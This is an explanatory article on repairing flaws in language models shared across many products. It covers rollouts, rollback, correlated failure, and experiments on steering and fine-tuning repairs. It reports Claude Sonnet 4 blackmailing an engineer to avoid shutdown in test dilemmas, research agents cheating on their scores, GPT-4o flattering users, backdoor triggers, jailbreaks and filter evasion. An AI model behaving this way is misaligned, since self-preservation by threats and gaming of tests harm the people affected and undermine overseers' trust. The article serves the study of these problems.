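# Responding to AI flaws once a model is built into widely used products

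## How one model reaches many products, and what can be changed after release

A large language model is a program that writes text one word or part of a word at a time, following patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. The patterns are stored in the model's weights, which in a large model are billions of numbers set during training. Training a leading model takes a great deal of money and computing power, so few companies do it, and many products with an AI feature run on a model that another company trained.

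The company that trains a model usually runs its own app, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, and also sells access through an API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. Those other companies are called downstream developers. A flaw in the model, meaning a property that can cause harm or failure whether or not it has done so yet, can appear in any of their products. The possible responses after release depend on which part of the chain from model to product contains the flaw and who controls that part.

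### The path of a request

Suppose a driver in a BMW asks Alexa+, Amazon's voice assistant, to suggest a restaurant. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, lists BMW, Bose, Sonos, LG and Samsung among the companies that have built Alexa+ into their products. The request goes from the car to Amazon's product layer, which is everything around the model in a product. This layer includes the system prompt (standing instructions sent to the model before the user's message), the memory of earlier conversations, tools such as a booking service, settings, filters, and the routing that picks a model for each request. According to Amazon (2026), the models come from its own Nova family and from Anthropic. If the routing picks Anthropic's Claude, the request goes through Amazon Bedrock, as Anthropic explained when it announced the arrangement. Bedrock is a cloud reseller, which means it offers models from several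 developers to business customers. Claude writes an answer, and the product layer turns it into speech.

Anthropic controls Claude's weights, and Amazon, as both downstream developer and reseller, controls nearly everything else in this case. It chooses which model to call, what instructions to send and what the assistant's tools may do. A small company that buys Claude through Bedrock controls only its own product layer. BMW and its driver are even further removed from the model, and a flaw in Claude could reach them through two companies' products.

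Business customers can sometimes turn off a model themselves. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Excel and other office programs, uses models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft turns Anthropic's models on by default for most commercial customers outside the UK, the European Union and its free-trade partners. A customer's administrator can turn them off, but the customer then loses some features. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is more complicated because OpenAI runs one copy for Copilot on its own machines and Microsoft runs another in its Azure cloud. According to Microsoft's customer notice *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026), the administrator's setting covers only the copy that OpenAI runs. If an administrator turned that copy off because of a flaw in GPT-5.6, Copilot could still use the same model through Azure.

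Apple's new Siri has a different arrangement. Apple set September 14, 2026 as the release date, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026). In a joint statement with Apple, Google (2026) announced that the next Apple models would build on its Gemini models, and Apple describes the result as five models custom-built with Google. Two run on the device and three on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for processing requests on servers without storing user data, so Siri's requests do not pass through the Gemini service that Google sells to others. If Google repaired a flaw in Gemini, Siri would presumably still have the flaw until Apple changed its own models. Changing the models on the phone would require updating each phone.

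### Learned behavior is not a line of code

When ordinary software misbehaves, an engineer can usually reproduce the fault, find the lines responsible, change them and test the result, but with a language model there may be no such lines. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless example. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, although nobody had told the model to talk about goblins. OpenAI attributes the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. Part of that training used a reward signal, a score that determines which kinds of answer become more likely. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this signal tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them.

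OpenAI rewarded goblin mentions in ChatGPT's Nerdy personality, but they also became more common outside it. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the goblin mentions. When OpenAI compared samples over the course of training, mentions without the Nerdy prompt had risen by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. OpenAI's explanation is that a rewarded quirk appears in more of the model's answers, and some of those answers become training examples for later models, which reinforces the quirk. This is the company's interpretation of its own internal data, and the comparison shows that the two rates rose together but doesn't isolate the cause. Still, the case illustrates why a repair to learned behavior is hard to confine, since the same weights produce the goblin mentions and all of the model's other output.

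Testing a fix is also harder because two identical requests can get different answers. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the service typically draws from among the likely ones. Developers could often reduce this randomness with a setting called temperature, but GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does not accept custom values for it, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. An engineer learns very little from one good answer after a fix, so the test has to run many times, with many wordings, to measure how often the flaw still appears. OpenAI's API reference, in a copy hosted by Apidog, describes model outputs as variable by nature and classes changes in a model's behavior between versions as "backwards-compatible", the software term for changes that should not break a customer's product. In most conventional software, a different answer to the same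 input could count as a breaking change.

Engineers also have more than the model's weights to check. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists what a fix may involve: prompts, safety policies, filters on retrieved documents, stored memories, model versions, adapters (small sets of added weights), tool permissions and data sources. For example, repairing the weights will not remove a false or malicious instruction stored in an assistant's memory.

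Some faults in AI products are ordinary bugs. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026, and three days later, according to its changelog, it fixed an error in image encoding, the step that prepares a picture for the model. The error had made both models worse at understanding images. Although the repair was quick and well defined, OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations, since a product tuned around the faulty version might now behave differently.

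### Snapshots and staged rollouts

Model developers keep several versions of a model in service at once. A snapshot is a fixed, dated version that a downstream developer can keep using until the model's developer retires it. For example, "gpt-5-2025-08-07" is GPT-5 as it stood on August 7, 2025. OpenAI plans to shut that snapshot down on December 11, 2026, so a product could have run on it for sixteen months. A downstream developer can instead use an alias, a name that points to whichever version is current. OpenAI's alias "chat-latest" follows the model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI changed what it points to at least four times between late June and late November 2026. For products in regular use, OpenAI recommends models other than "chat-latest".

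A downstream developer who follows an alias gets each repair automatically, along with any regressions, which are things that work less well after the change than before. A developer who pins a snapshot avoids unexpected changes but keeps that snapshot's flaws. When a model's developer announces that it has fixed a problem, products on older snapshots may still have it, and their users have no easy way to tell. A model's behavior can also change while its name stays the same, as happened when the image repair changed results for GPT-6 Sol and Luna.

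The other common precaution is staged rollout, in which the developer releases a change to a small share of traffic, watches for problems, and widens the release if nothing goes wrong. Engineers call the first step a canary deployment, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang include it among the standard defenses for a live system. Before updating ChatGPT, OpenAI gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's.

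How much a staged release protects users depends on whether the problem appears before the release is complete, and in something the company measures. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the small test had looked good. The full rollout began on a Thursday and finished on the Friday, but the problem became clear to the company only on Sunday, when no unaffected group was left to protect. Microsoft gave customers more time when it added the models that OpenAI runs to Copilot in July 2026. Administrators had fifteen days to decline before the setting was turned on automatically.

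### The levers, from fastest to slowest

Developers have published few figures for how long it takes to repair a live model, and the most precise come from OpenAI. The order below is therefore more certain than the durations.

Editing a system prompt takes hours. OpenAI edited its prompt late on the Sunday in April 2025 when it concluded that the GPT-4o update had gone wrong. The new text can reach every conversation in the product that uses the prompt, but none in other products. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* documentation page, changes to the prompts in the company's own apps do not apply to the Claude API. A company that uses Claude through the API writes its own system prompt and would have to add its own correction. Anthropic's apps also use several versions of the prompt for different kinds of chat, so a correction may need to go into more than one.

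An added instruction can change how a released model behaves without changing its weights. When OpenAI's staff noticed that GPT-5.5 was still fond of goblins in Codex, the company's coding tool, OpenAI added an instruction never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless clearly relevant, as quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. OpenAI then published a command that starts Codex without that instruction, for users who wanted the creatures back. They could get them back because the habit was still in the model's weights.

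A filter is a separate, usually smaller program that checks messages going into the model and answers coming out. *Position* (2026), a paper on copyright, describes filters as a wrapper around a frozen model, cheap to deploy and quick to update because the model doesn't need retraining. Tightening an existing filter only requires changing its settings, but building one for a new kind of flaw takes longer because someone has to collect examples and train it. A filter in the developer's app covers that app, while one on the API can also cover other companies' products. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra through the API, where it checks the model's work as an agent in supported requests and can stop a conversation for review. These checks run while the agent works, so it may have acted before a check raises an alarm. Filters don't make the model itself any less capable of giving the bad answer. Hashemi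 Natanzi and Tang point out that people get past filters by changing the formatting, characters or language, and that filters can also block harmless requests.

Switching off a feature can also be quick once the developer knows which feature is causing the problem, though finding out may take months. Everyone who uses the feature loses it, including those who liked it. After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, the version of GPT-5.4 then in ChatGPT mentioned goblins less often. The rate rose again with GPT-5.5, even though that model never had the personality. Retiring the personality had removed the setting in which the habit was most common, but the habit remained in the training data.

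Anyone who controls routing can send requests to an older model if that model is still in service. A downstream developer may need to change only one model name in the code, which takes minutes, and then test the product, which takes longer. Testing is needed because the same prompt can work differently on another version, according to the API reference. The developer can also move only the affected requests, such as those with images. Switching helps only that developer's product, so every other company using the newer model has to make the same decision for itself.

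Rollback returns the whole live service to an earlier version. OpenAI began rolling back GPT-4o on the Monday after its system prompt edit and says the process took around 24 hours, a pace it chose to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version before paying users did, according to a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that appears in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). Rollback removes the new weights from service for all users, which none of the quicker measures does. It also discards the update's improvements, which in this case included work on memory and fresher data, and brings back the old version's flaws. It can't fix a flaw that the earlier version also had.

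Only retraining changes what the model has learned. OpenAI usually takes an existing base model, trains it further on examples of good answers, and then adjusts it by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's attempts. To fix the goblin problem, it removed the faulty signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it still had the problem when OpenAI released it in April 2026. The first clear sign had come in November 2025. A fix by retraining can reasonably be expected to take months. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, or about one every ten weeks, and a repair that misses one update has to wait for another. The fix then reaches only the products that switch to the corrected model.

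Withdrawing a model, which means shutting it down for everyone, is deliberately slow because customers need time to move to another. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialized variants, and perhaps two weeks for previews. But on October 14, 2026, it gave three months' notice for snapshots of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which the six-month rule seems to cover. The policy allows faster withdrawal when safety or legal compliance requires it. When a model shuts down, so do the versions that customers have fine-tuned, meaning trained further on their own data. Some customers may be able to keep using a retired model by paying for dedicated capacity.

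All of this assumes that the developer, or a reseller it deals with, runs the model. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. They can post a corrected version and ask people to switch, but they cannot recall the copies already on other people's machines.

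## Theory: why a flaw in a shared model does more harm

Repairing a flawed model takes from hours to months, and the model usually keeps answering requests in the meantime. Three calculations show why that delay does more harm when a model is widely used. The first two apply to any service with a lot of traffic, and the third to cases where many products share one model.

### Exposure

The number of harmful answers that a flaw produces is roughly:

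requests per day × share of requests affected × days until the developer finds and repairs the flaw

Suppose a service handles 200 million requests a day, and an update makes one answer in 1,000 harmful. The developer notices after three days and needs one more day to restore the old version. By then the service has given 800,000 harmful answers, at 200,000 a day. A product with the same flaw and 20,000 requests a day would have given 80 over the same four days.

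Because the factors multiply, halving the time to repair prevents as much harm as halving the share affected. (Developers rarely publish that share, though Anthropic has for some faults in Claude.) A staged rollout reduces the first factor. If only 1% of traffic had received the update, the same four days would have produced 8,000 harmful answers. But there would also have been a hundredth as many complaints, so the developer might have taken longer to notice. The formula ignores how bad each answer is, so an irrelevant mention of a goblin counts as much as a wrong drug dose unless someone adds a weight for severity.

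This calculation gives no reason to prefer many models to one. If the 200 million requests went to 1,000 separate models, each as likely to have such a flaw and as slow to be repaired, the expected number of harmful answers would be the same.

### Rare flaws

Suppose a flaw appears in each conversation with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that a test of n conversations shows it at least once is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For a flaw that occurs once in a million conversations, a test of 100,000 has about a 9.5% chance of showing it. The developer will most likely release the model without seeing the flaw, and in a billion real conversations it will appear about 1,000 times. A 95% chance of seeing it before release would take about three million test conversations, and someone would still have to recognize the bad answer among them.

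The same arithmetic makes it hard to confirm a repair. If the developer runs another 100,000 conversations after the fix and doesn't see the flaw, that is only weak evidence that the fix worked, because a useless fix would have given the same result about 90% of the time. Tests aimed at the flaw's trigger need far fewer conversations. If the flaw appears in one of every 100 conversations of a particular kind, 300 conversations of that kind give a 95% chance of seeing it. Attackers also search for triggers, so a flaw that is rare in ordinary use may be common under attack.

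Models trained on the same data can all miss the same rare cases. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) covers what happens when several models learn from one dataset. If a group makes up a fraction p of the population, a random sample of n people includes none of its members with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a group of one in 100,000 and a sample of 100,000 people, that probability is about 37%. None of the models would then have any evidence about the group, and all of them might reject the same qualified applicant. Retraining on the same sample with different random settings can help when the error came from chance in training. Cohen and colleagues prove that when the sample itself is the cause, the remedy is generally more data.

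### Correlated failure

Now suppose that N products each have a probability p of failing in a given month. The correlation r between any two of them is 0 if their failures are unrelated and 1 if they always fail together. The expected number of failures is Np whatever the correlation, but the variance, which measures how widely the number swings around that average, is:

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

Each product adds p(1 − p) to the variance, and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of products adds rp(1 − p). The formula is the sum of these terms.

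If 1,000 products each have a 1% chance of failing in a given month, the expected number of failures is 10 a month, whether or not the failures are correlated. If they are independent, the standard deviation is about 3, so most months have between 7 and 13 failures. If all the products share one fault, the standard deviation is about 99. On average, nothing fails in 99 months out of 100, and all 1,000 products fail in the other month. Even a modest correlation (r = 0.1) raises the standard deviation to about 32.

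If 1,000 failures in one month are exactly a hundred times as bad as 10, failures that happen together do no more harm in the long run than the same number spread out. But 1,000 failures at once are often more than a hundred times as bad. When 10 pharmacies out of 1,000 lose the software that checks prescriptions, customers can go to another pharmacy, but when all 1,000 lose it, they can't. The model's developer may also be unable to help 1,000 pharmacies at once. However, people would notice the problem much sooner.

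### When competitors share an algorithm

Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with planting a single crop, where the usual worry is that one disease could destroy the whole harvest. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nothing goes wrong with it.

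In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm and it ranks a good candidate too low, both are likely to pass that person over, whereas an independent evaluator might have ranked them higher.

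The proof starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with the algorithm or its own evaluator. Suppose the firm uses its own evaluator and the rival then switches to its own too. The switch doesn't affect the firm when it hires first, but helps it when it hires second, because a less accurate rival more often leaves the best candidate behind. Both firms would therefore be better off if neither used the algorithm than if both did. But if the algorithm is slightly more accurate, each firm does better by using it whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up worse off. The result resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

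The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are mostly small. In one with three candidates, the combined quality of the people hired is about 4% lower. In another with three firms, each firm's average falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and a much more accurate algorithm leaves both firms better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) shows that in a more general hiring market, letting firms choose freely loses at most half of the best possible total. The paper nonetheless concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets.

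This mechanism applies only when users compete for the same people or things. Two users who ask a chatbot about a rash aren't competing, so it doesn't apply to them. It could apply to products that use a language model to screen job applicants, rank suppliers or pick investments.

### The same people failed everywhere

A shared algorithm can also change who suffers from errors without changing how many errors there are. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this by dividing the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of applicants. If their mistakes are independent, 0.1% of applicants are wrongly rejected by all three. If they make the same mistakes, 10% are, and the ratio is 100. An audit of any one employer would find a 10% error rate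 in both cases.

In the experiments, systems that shared training data had higher ratios. Results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks. Systems built on the same model therefore don't always fail the same people.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, dispute the conclusion that monoculture shuts more people out. (Raghavan is also a co-author of the 2021 hiring model.) They point out that with 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people are left without work however the firms rank them. A candidate rejected by one firm may still be hired by the next, because the first firm's choice is no longer available and the runner-up may now be at the top of the list.

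They also question whether monoculture is more likely to exclude a whole social group. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the bottom, it is, because the shared algorithm shuts that group out completely. But if no algorithm is that biased, a shared one cannot exclude an entire group, while a mixture of algorithms still could by chance.

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of independent information more seriously. In their simulations of hiring from 1,000 candidates, firms with independent estimates chose better people than firms sharing one equally accurate estimate. A shared system that averaged all the independent estimates did best, although the cost of collecting them could make it impractical. Perhaps the most compelling objection, in their view, is that a shared system may stop trying options that looked bad early on. Separate systems are less likely to all drop the same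 good option, though many online platforms already experiment deliberately to avoid dropping options too early.

Their defense against the charge of exclusion works because jobs are limited, as they acknowledge, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to later work. The defense is much weaker for most uses of a chatbot. If a model gives bad medical advice to people who write in a certain dialect, nobody else gets better advice as a result. Those people would get the same bad advice from every product that passes the model's answers on unchanged, so more people would be harmed in total than if some products used a model without the flaw.

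### One repair can also reach everyone

Sharing a model can also make flaws easier to correct. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when outcomes depend on one algorithm than when they depend on many interacting ones. Bommasani and colleagues also acknowledge that improvements to a shared component spread widely.

A flaw in a shared model could be found much sooner. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of 1,000 companies has a 0.1% chance per day of noticing a certain flaw and tracing it to the model. A company with its own model would take 1,000 days on average to find the flaw. If all 1,000 use the same model and notice independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one will find it on the first day. The others benefit only if that company reports the flaw, the developer fixes it, and they switch to the corrected version.

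A faulty repair spreads in the same way. If the corrected model is worse at some other task, every product that adopts it may get worse at that task at the same time. A developer whose model runs in 1,000 products therefore has more reason than a developer with one product to repair flaws quickly and to test the repairs.

### Do several suppliers help?

Using models from more than one company is an obvious precaution, but how much it helps depends on whether they fail independently. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. For the third, they had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description.

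The researchers took multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrong and counted how often the models gave the same wrong answer. The average was 60% across the 71 models, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across the 349 models it was 42%, compared with about 13%. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

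Random guessing is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and two unrelated models could choose the same one. The study's hiring simulation gives a better idea of the practical consequences. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms had chosen at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. With models assigned to firms at random, about 20% received none. If every firm had used the same model's ranking, the figure would have been 75%. Using different models therefore left far fewer applicants without an interview than using one model would have, but far more than independent choices would have. Some of the excluded 20% may also have been unsuitable for the job, in which case it was correct to reject them.

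In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. If the models are equally accurate, averaging three forecasts with that correlation reduces the error variance by only about 15%, whereas averaging three independent forecasts would reduce it by two thirds. Part of the correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could foresee produces a similar error in every forecast. Spiro found no clear sign that the models' biases had spread to human forecasters, but the test was too small to rule it out.

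These models date from 2025 or earlier, but a September 2026 study by Ross, So and colleagues, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, includes some newer ones. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios, removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and measured how closely the remaining parts matched. The match was closer between more capable models, while coming from the same company made no significant difference. The seven models form only 21 overlapping pairs, so this is weak evidence about models in general. Kim and colleagues, who tested far more models, did find that the company mattered.

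Ross and colleagues also show why adding more models stops helping. As in the variance formula above, they divide the variance of the average trade into two parts. One part shrinks as the number of traders grows, while the other, equal to the correlation times the variance of a single trader, does not. In their data the second part was 0.010, about half of a single model's variance of 0.021, so adding more models with the same average correlation could never remove more than about half of the variance.

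They then simulated a market in which AI models traded alongside participants who bought and sold at random. With accurate information, the price followed the asset's true value more closely as the share of AI traders rose. In a second version, every AI trader read commentary claiming the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were AI models, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Whether agreement between models helped or did harm therefore depended on whether their shared information was correct. The market had only one asset. Each run also used a single family of models, so the simulation didn't test whether mixing suppliers would have helped. Mixing them might not have helped much, since all the AI traders read the same false commentary.

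*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) found that models which look different from the outside often share a small number of security weaknesses too. The overlap grew when developers trained several models on the outputs of one "teacher" model, a common way to build a capable model cheaply. As this training went on, the group's resistance to attack fell faster than that of its individual members. A company that tests each supplier's model separately could therefore overestimate how much protection it gets from using several.

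The studies deal mainly with mistakes that models make because of what they learned or were told. A second supplier should be more useful against a fault that one company introduces in a single release. For example, a competitor was unlikely to make the same image-encoding error as OpenAI in the same week, so a downstream developer could have sent its image requests to the competitor's model until OpenAI fixed the error.

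## Experiments on repairing a model: what a fix breaks

Sending requests to a competitor's model is only a temporary solution, and most downstream developers will eventually want the original model repaired. A good repair stops the bad behavior in more than the reported cases and leaves the model's other behavior unchanged. Researchers have measured how well repairs do both, mostly on small models whose weights anyone can download.

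Developers can repair a known bad behavior by adding system prompt instructions or filters, by fine-tuning the model on examples of better answers, or by activation steering, which changes the model's internal activity as it runs without changing its weights. Researchers have mostly tested fine-tuning and steering, while most of the evidence on instructions and filters comes from the companies that use them.

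### A repair that passes its own test

Suppose a chatbot tells a user how to get into someone else's email account. The developer trains it to refuse, then repeats the reported request 100 times, and the model refuses every time. A tester then writes 19 variations on the request, including rewordings, a French translation and versions with typing errors. The model refuses 12 of them and answers seven. Counting the original request, the repair works on 13 of 20 versions, or 65%.

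The tester also writes ten harmless requests that look similar, such as how to get back into your own account after losing your phone. The model used to answer all ten and now refuses four.

Both problems could arise because the model learned to refuse when it sees certain words, whatever the user wants. It would then refuse harmless requests that contain those words and answer harmful ones that don't. The developer's test could not reveal this because it used only the request that the repair was built for. A general knowledge test probably wouldn't reveal it either, since few of its questions are about getting into email accounts.

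### Activation steering and PatchBench

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can run the model on the same prompts with a refusing ending and with a complying one, and record how the activations differ. The typical difference, r, gives a direction that corresponds to refusing. Steering adds it to the activations h while the model runs:

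h′ = h + αr

The number α sets how hard to push. Since the weights stay the same, a developer can turn steering off at any time.

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured how this kind of repair affects a model's answers to similar requests. They started with 27,870 prompts from 37 public collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to answer something it should refuse. After removing duplicates and unsuitable prompts, they gave the remaining 15,314 to eight open models. An automatic classifier found 6,380 harmful answers. A language model ranked these by harmfulness, and the researchers checked the top 200 for each model by hand and kept 50 per model, which gave them 400 verified failures, each linked to the model that produced it.

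The eight lists contain 309 different prompts, of which 68 appear for more than one model. This is some evidence that models share failures. The true overlap could be larger, because each list includes only a model's 50 worst cases.

For each failure, another language model wrote 29 neighboring prompts. Nineteen were harmful: ten paraphrases, two translations, and seven versions with altered punctuation, capitals or spelling. The other ten were harmless. Five kept the structure of the original request but gave it an innocent purpose, and five used its harmful words in an innocent question. The two scores are the share of harmful prompts, including the original, that the repaired model refuses and the share of harmless prompts that it still answers.

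The main experiment compared four steering methods on four models with about 3 to 8 billion weights. It also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The table shows averages across the four models.

| Method | How it pushes the model toward refusing | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbors answered | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | Does not push | 30.4% | 98.4% | None |
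| AST | Equally hard on every prompt | 90.2% | 51.5% | −16.5 points |
| CAST | Only on prompts that resemble known harmful ones | 72.5% | 80.3% | −1.3 points |
| AdaSteer | With a strength set for each prompt, and a counter-push for harmless ones | 85.3% | 83.1% | −6.0 points |
| AlphaSteer | With a push calculated to be near zero for harmless prompts | 79.8% | 89.7% | −7.0 points |

Even without steering, the models refused 30% of the harmful prompts, although every set was built around a request that the model had answered. Slightly rewording a request was often enough to make the model refuse it.

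AST produced the most refusals, but it also made the models refuse almost half of the harmless neighbors. Google's Gemma 4B went from answering 98.8% of them to answering 28.4%. The more selective methods caused fewer of these mistaken refusals, though how many depended on the model. With AlphaSteer, Alibaba's Qwen 3B refused 92.5% of the harmful prompts and still answered 94.2% of the harmless neighbors, while Meta's Llama 8B answered only 73.8%.

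MMLU scores did not reflect much of this damage. When the researchers applied CAST to Llama 8B, its MMLU score fell by 0.07 points, but the share of harmless neighbors it answered fell by 26.3 points. A developer who checked only MMLU would have concluded that the repair did almost no damage. When they applied AdaSteer to Mistral 7B, its MMLU score fell by nearly 12 points, but the share of harmless neighbors it answered fell by only about 3 points. Developers therefore need both kinds of test.

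The kinds of harmless prompts that were refused differed too. AlphaSteer made Llama 8B refuse mainly harmless prompts with the same structure as a harmful one, while CAST made Gemma 4B refuse mainly those with the same words. A tester who wrote only one of these kinds of prompts would have missed one of the problems.

The scores depend on an automatic classifier, which agreed with the majority of three human judges on 92.6% of 202 answers. Results were similar when a different language model wrote the neighbors. A bigger limitation is that Canesse and colleagues fitted each method once per model and then applied it to all 50 failures. This tested a general push toward refusing, and a repair aimed at a single failure might do less damage. On the other hand, they chose the steering strength using neighbors of the same kinds as those in the final test, so a developer who tuned a method only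 to refuse harmful prompts would probably do worse.

### Whether a training fix generalizes

Fine-tuning can also make a model pass a test without fixing the wider problem. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to repair a serious fault in Claude Sonnet 4. In fictional dilemmas, the model sometimes acted unethically to reach its goal, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Its average rate of unethical behavior across three such tests was 22%.

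The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new answers in which the assistant explained its ethical reasons more fully, and the rate fell to about 3%. With almost three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

Training on cases like the test nearly solved the problem as measured by that test, but it didn't reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. It also made the test less useful, since a good score might now mean only that the model had learned to handle that type of dilemma. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such cases, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in other ways,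 so this comparison alone doesn't show that the training data was responsible.

A different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the assistant for advice, worked better. The assistant never has to decide what to do itself. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this data improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model did best overall in an automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues think the advice teaches the model why some actions are better than others. The answers had to be good for this to work. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each one to fit Anthropic's written principles, the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

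A developer can also make a fix more general by training against several different tests at once. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, invented claims and flattering agreement with the user. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. They repeated this process for up to two days.

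For each fault, the agents worked on three to five tests. The score for a test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A method that raises a model's score from 60% to 90% has achieved three-quarters of the possible improvement. The researchers combined these fractions across tests using a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. This meant an agent couldn't succeed by doing very well on one test and ignoring another.

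For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the results on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing reduced misbehavior in nearly all the audits, which were longer conversations. But when the agents had only one test to work on, the improvement did not generalize, which fits what happened with Claude Sonnet 4.

The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults the researchers made proposals for. The comparison favored the agents, since each human idea was tried once and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Even so, if agents can do the same for commercial models, finding a training fix could take days, though the developer would still have to test and release it. The experimenters excluded 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs for cheating. Some agents had resubmitted the same method,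 hoping to score higher by chance, and others had built training data to imitate the test.

Chen and colleagues checked for side effects with three tests: MMLU, a set of school mathematics problems, and a test of following instructions. They rejected a method only if the loss on one of these was clearly larger than chance variation. PatchBench gives reason to doubt that such checks are enough, because a model could pass all three and still refuse harmless requests similar to the ones it was trained to refuse.

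A developer may have only one reported failure to work from. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Patcher*, point out that ordinary fine-tuning often fits that one case too closely. They study backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone plants through the training data to make a model drop its refusals. A trigger can be as ordinary as the phrase "Current year: 2026". If the developer only teaches the model to refuse the reported request, the same trigger will still work with other requests.

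Patcher first estimates how strongly each word in the reported prompt affects the probability of the bad answer, and treats the most influential words as the likely trigger. It then trains the model to refuse harmful requests with and without those words, and penalizes changes to the model's answers to harmless requests. Gao and colleagues report that this removed the backdoors and kept the models useful. The method depends on a few identifiable words causing the bad answer, and many flaws have no such trigger.

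A fix that works on one model may also have a different effect on the next. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave. Developers therefore have to retest old fixes on each new model. OpenAI, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods. Keeping a list of harmless requests that resemble the old jailbreaks would also let developers check whether the new model refuses too much.

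### From small models to the largest ones

Outside researchers can steer or retrain a model only if they have its weights, so most of these experiments use small open models. Such experiments can reveal ways a repair can go wrong. The Llama 8B result, for example, shows that a repair can do a lot of damage while leaving the MMLU score almost unchanged. But the results are a poor guide to how much damage the same repair would do in a large commercial model.

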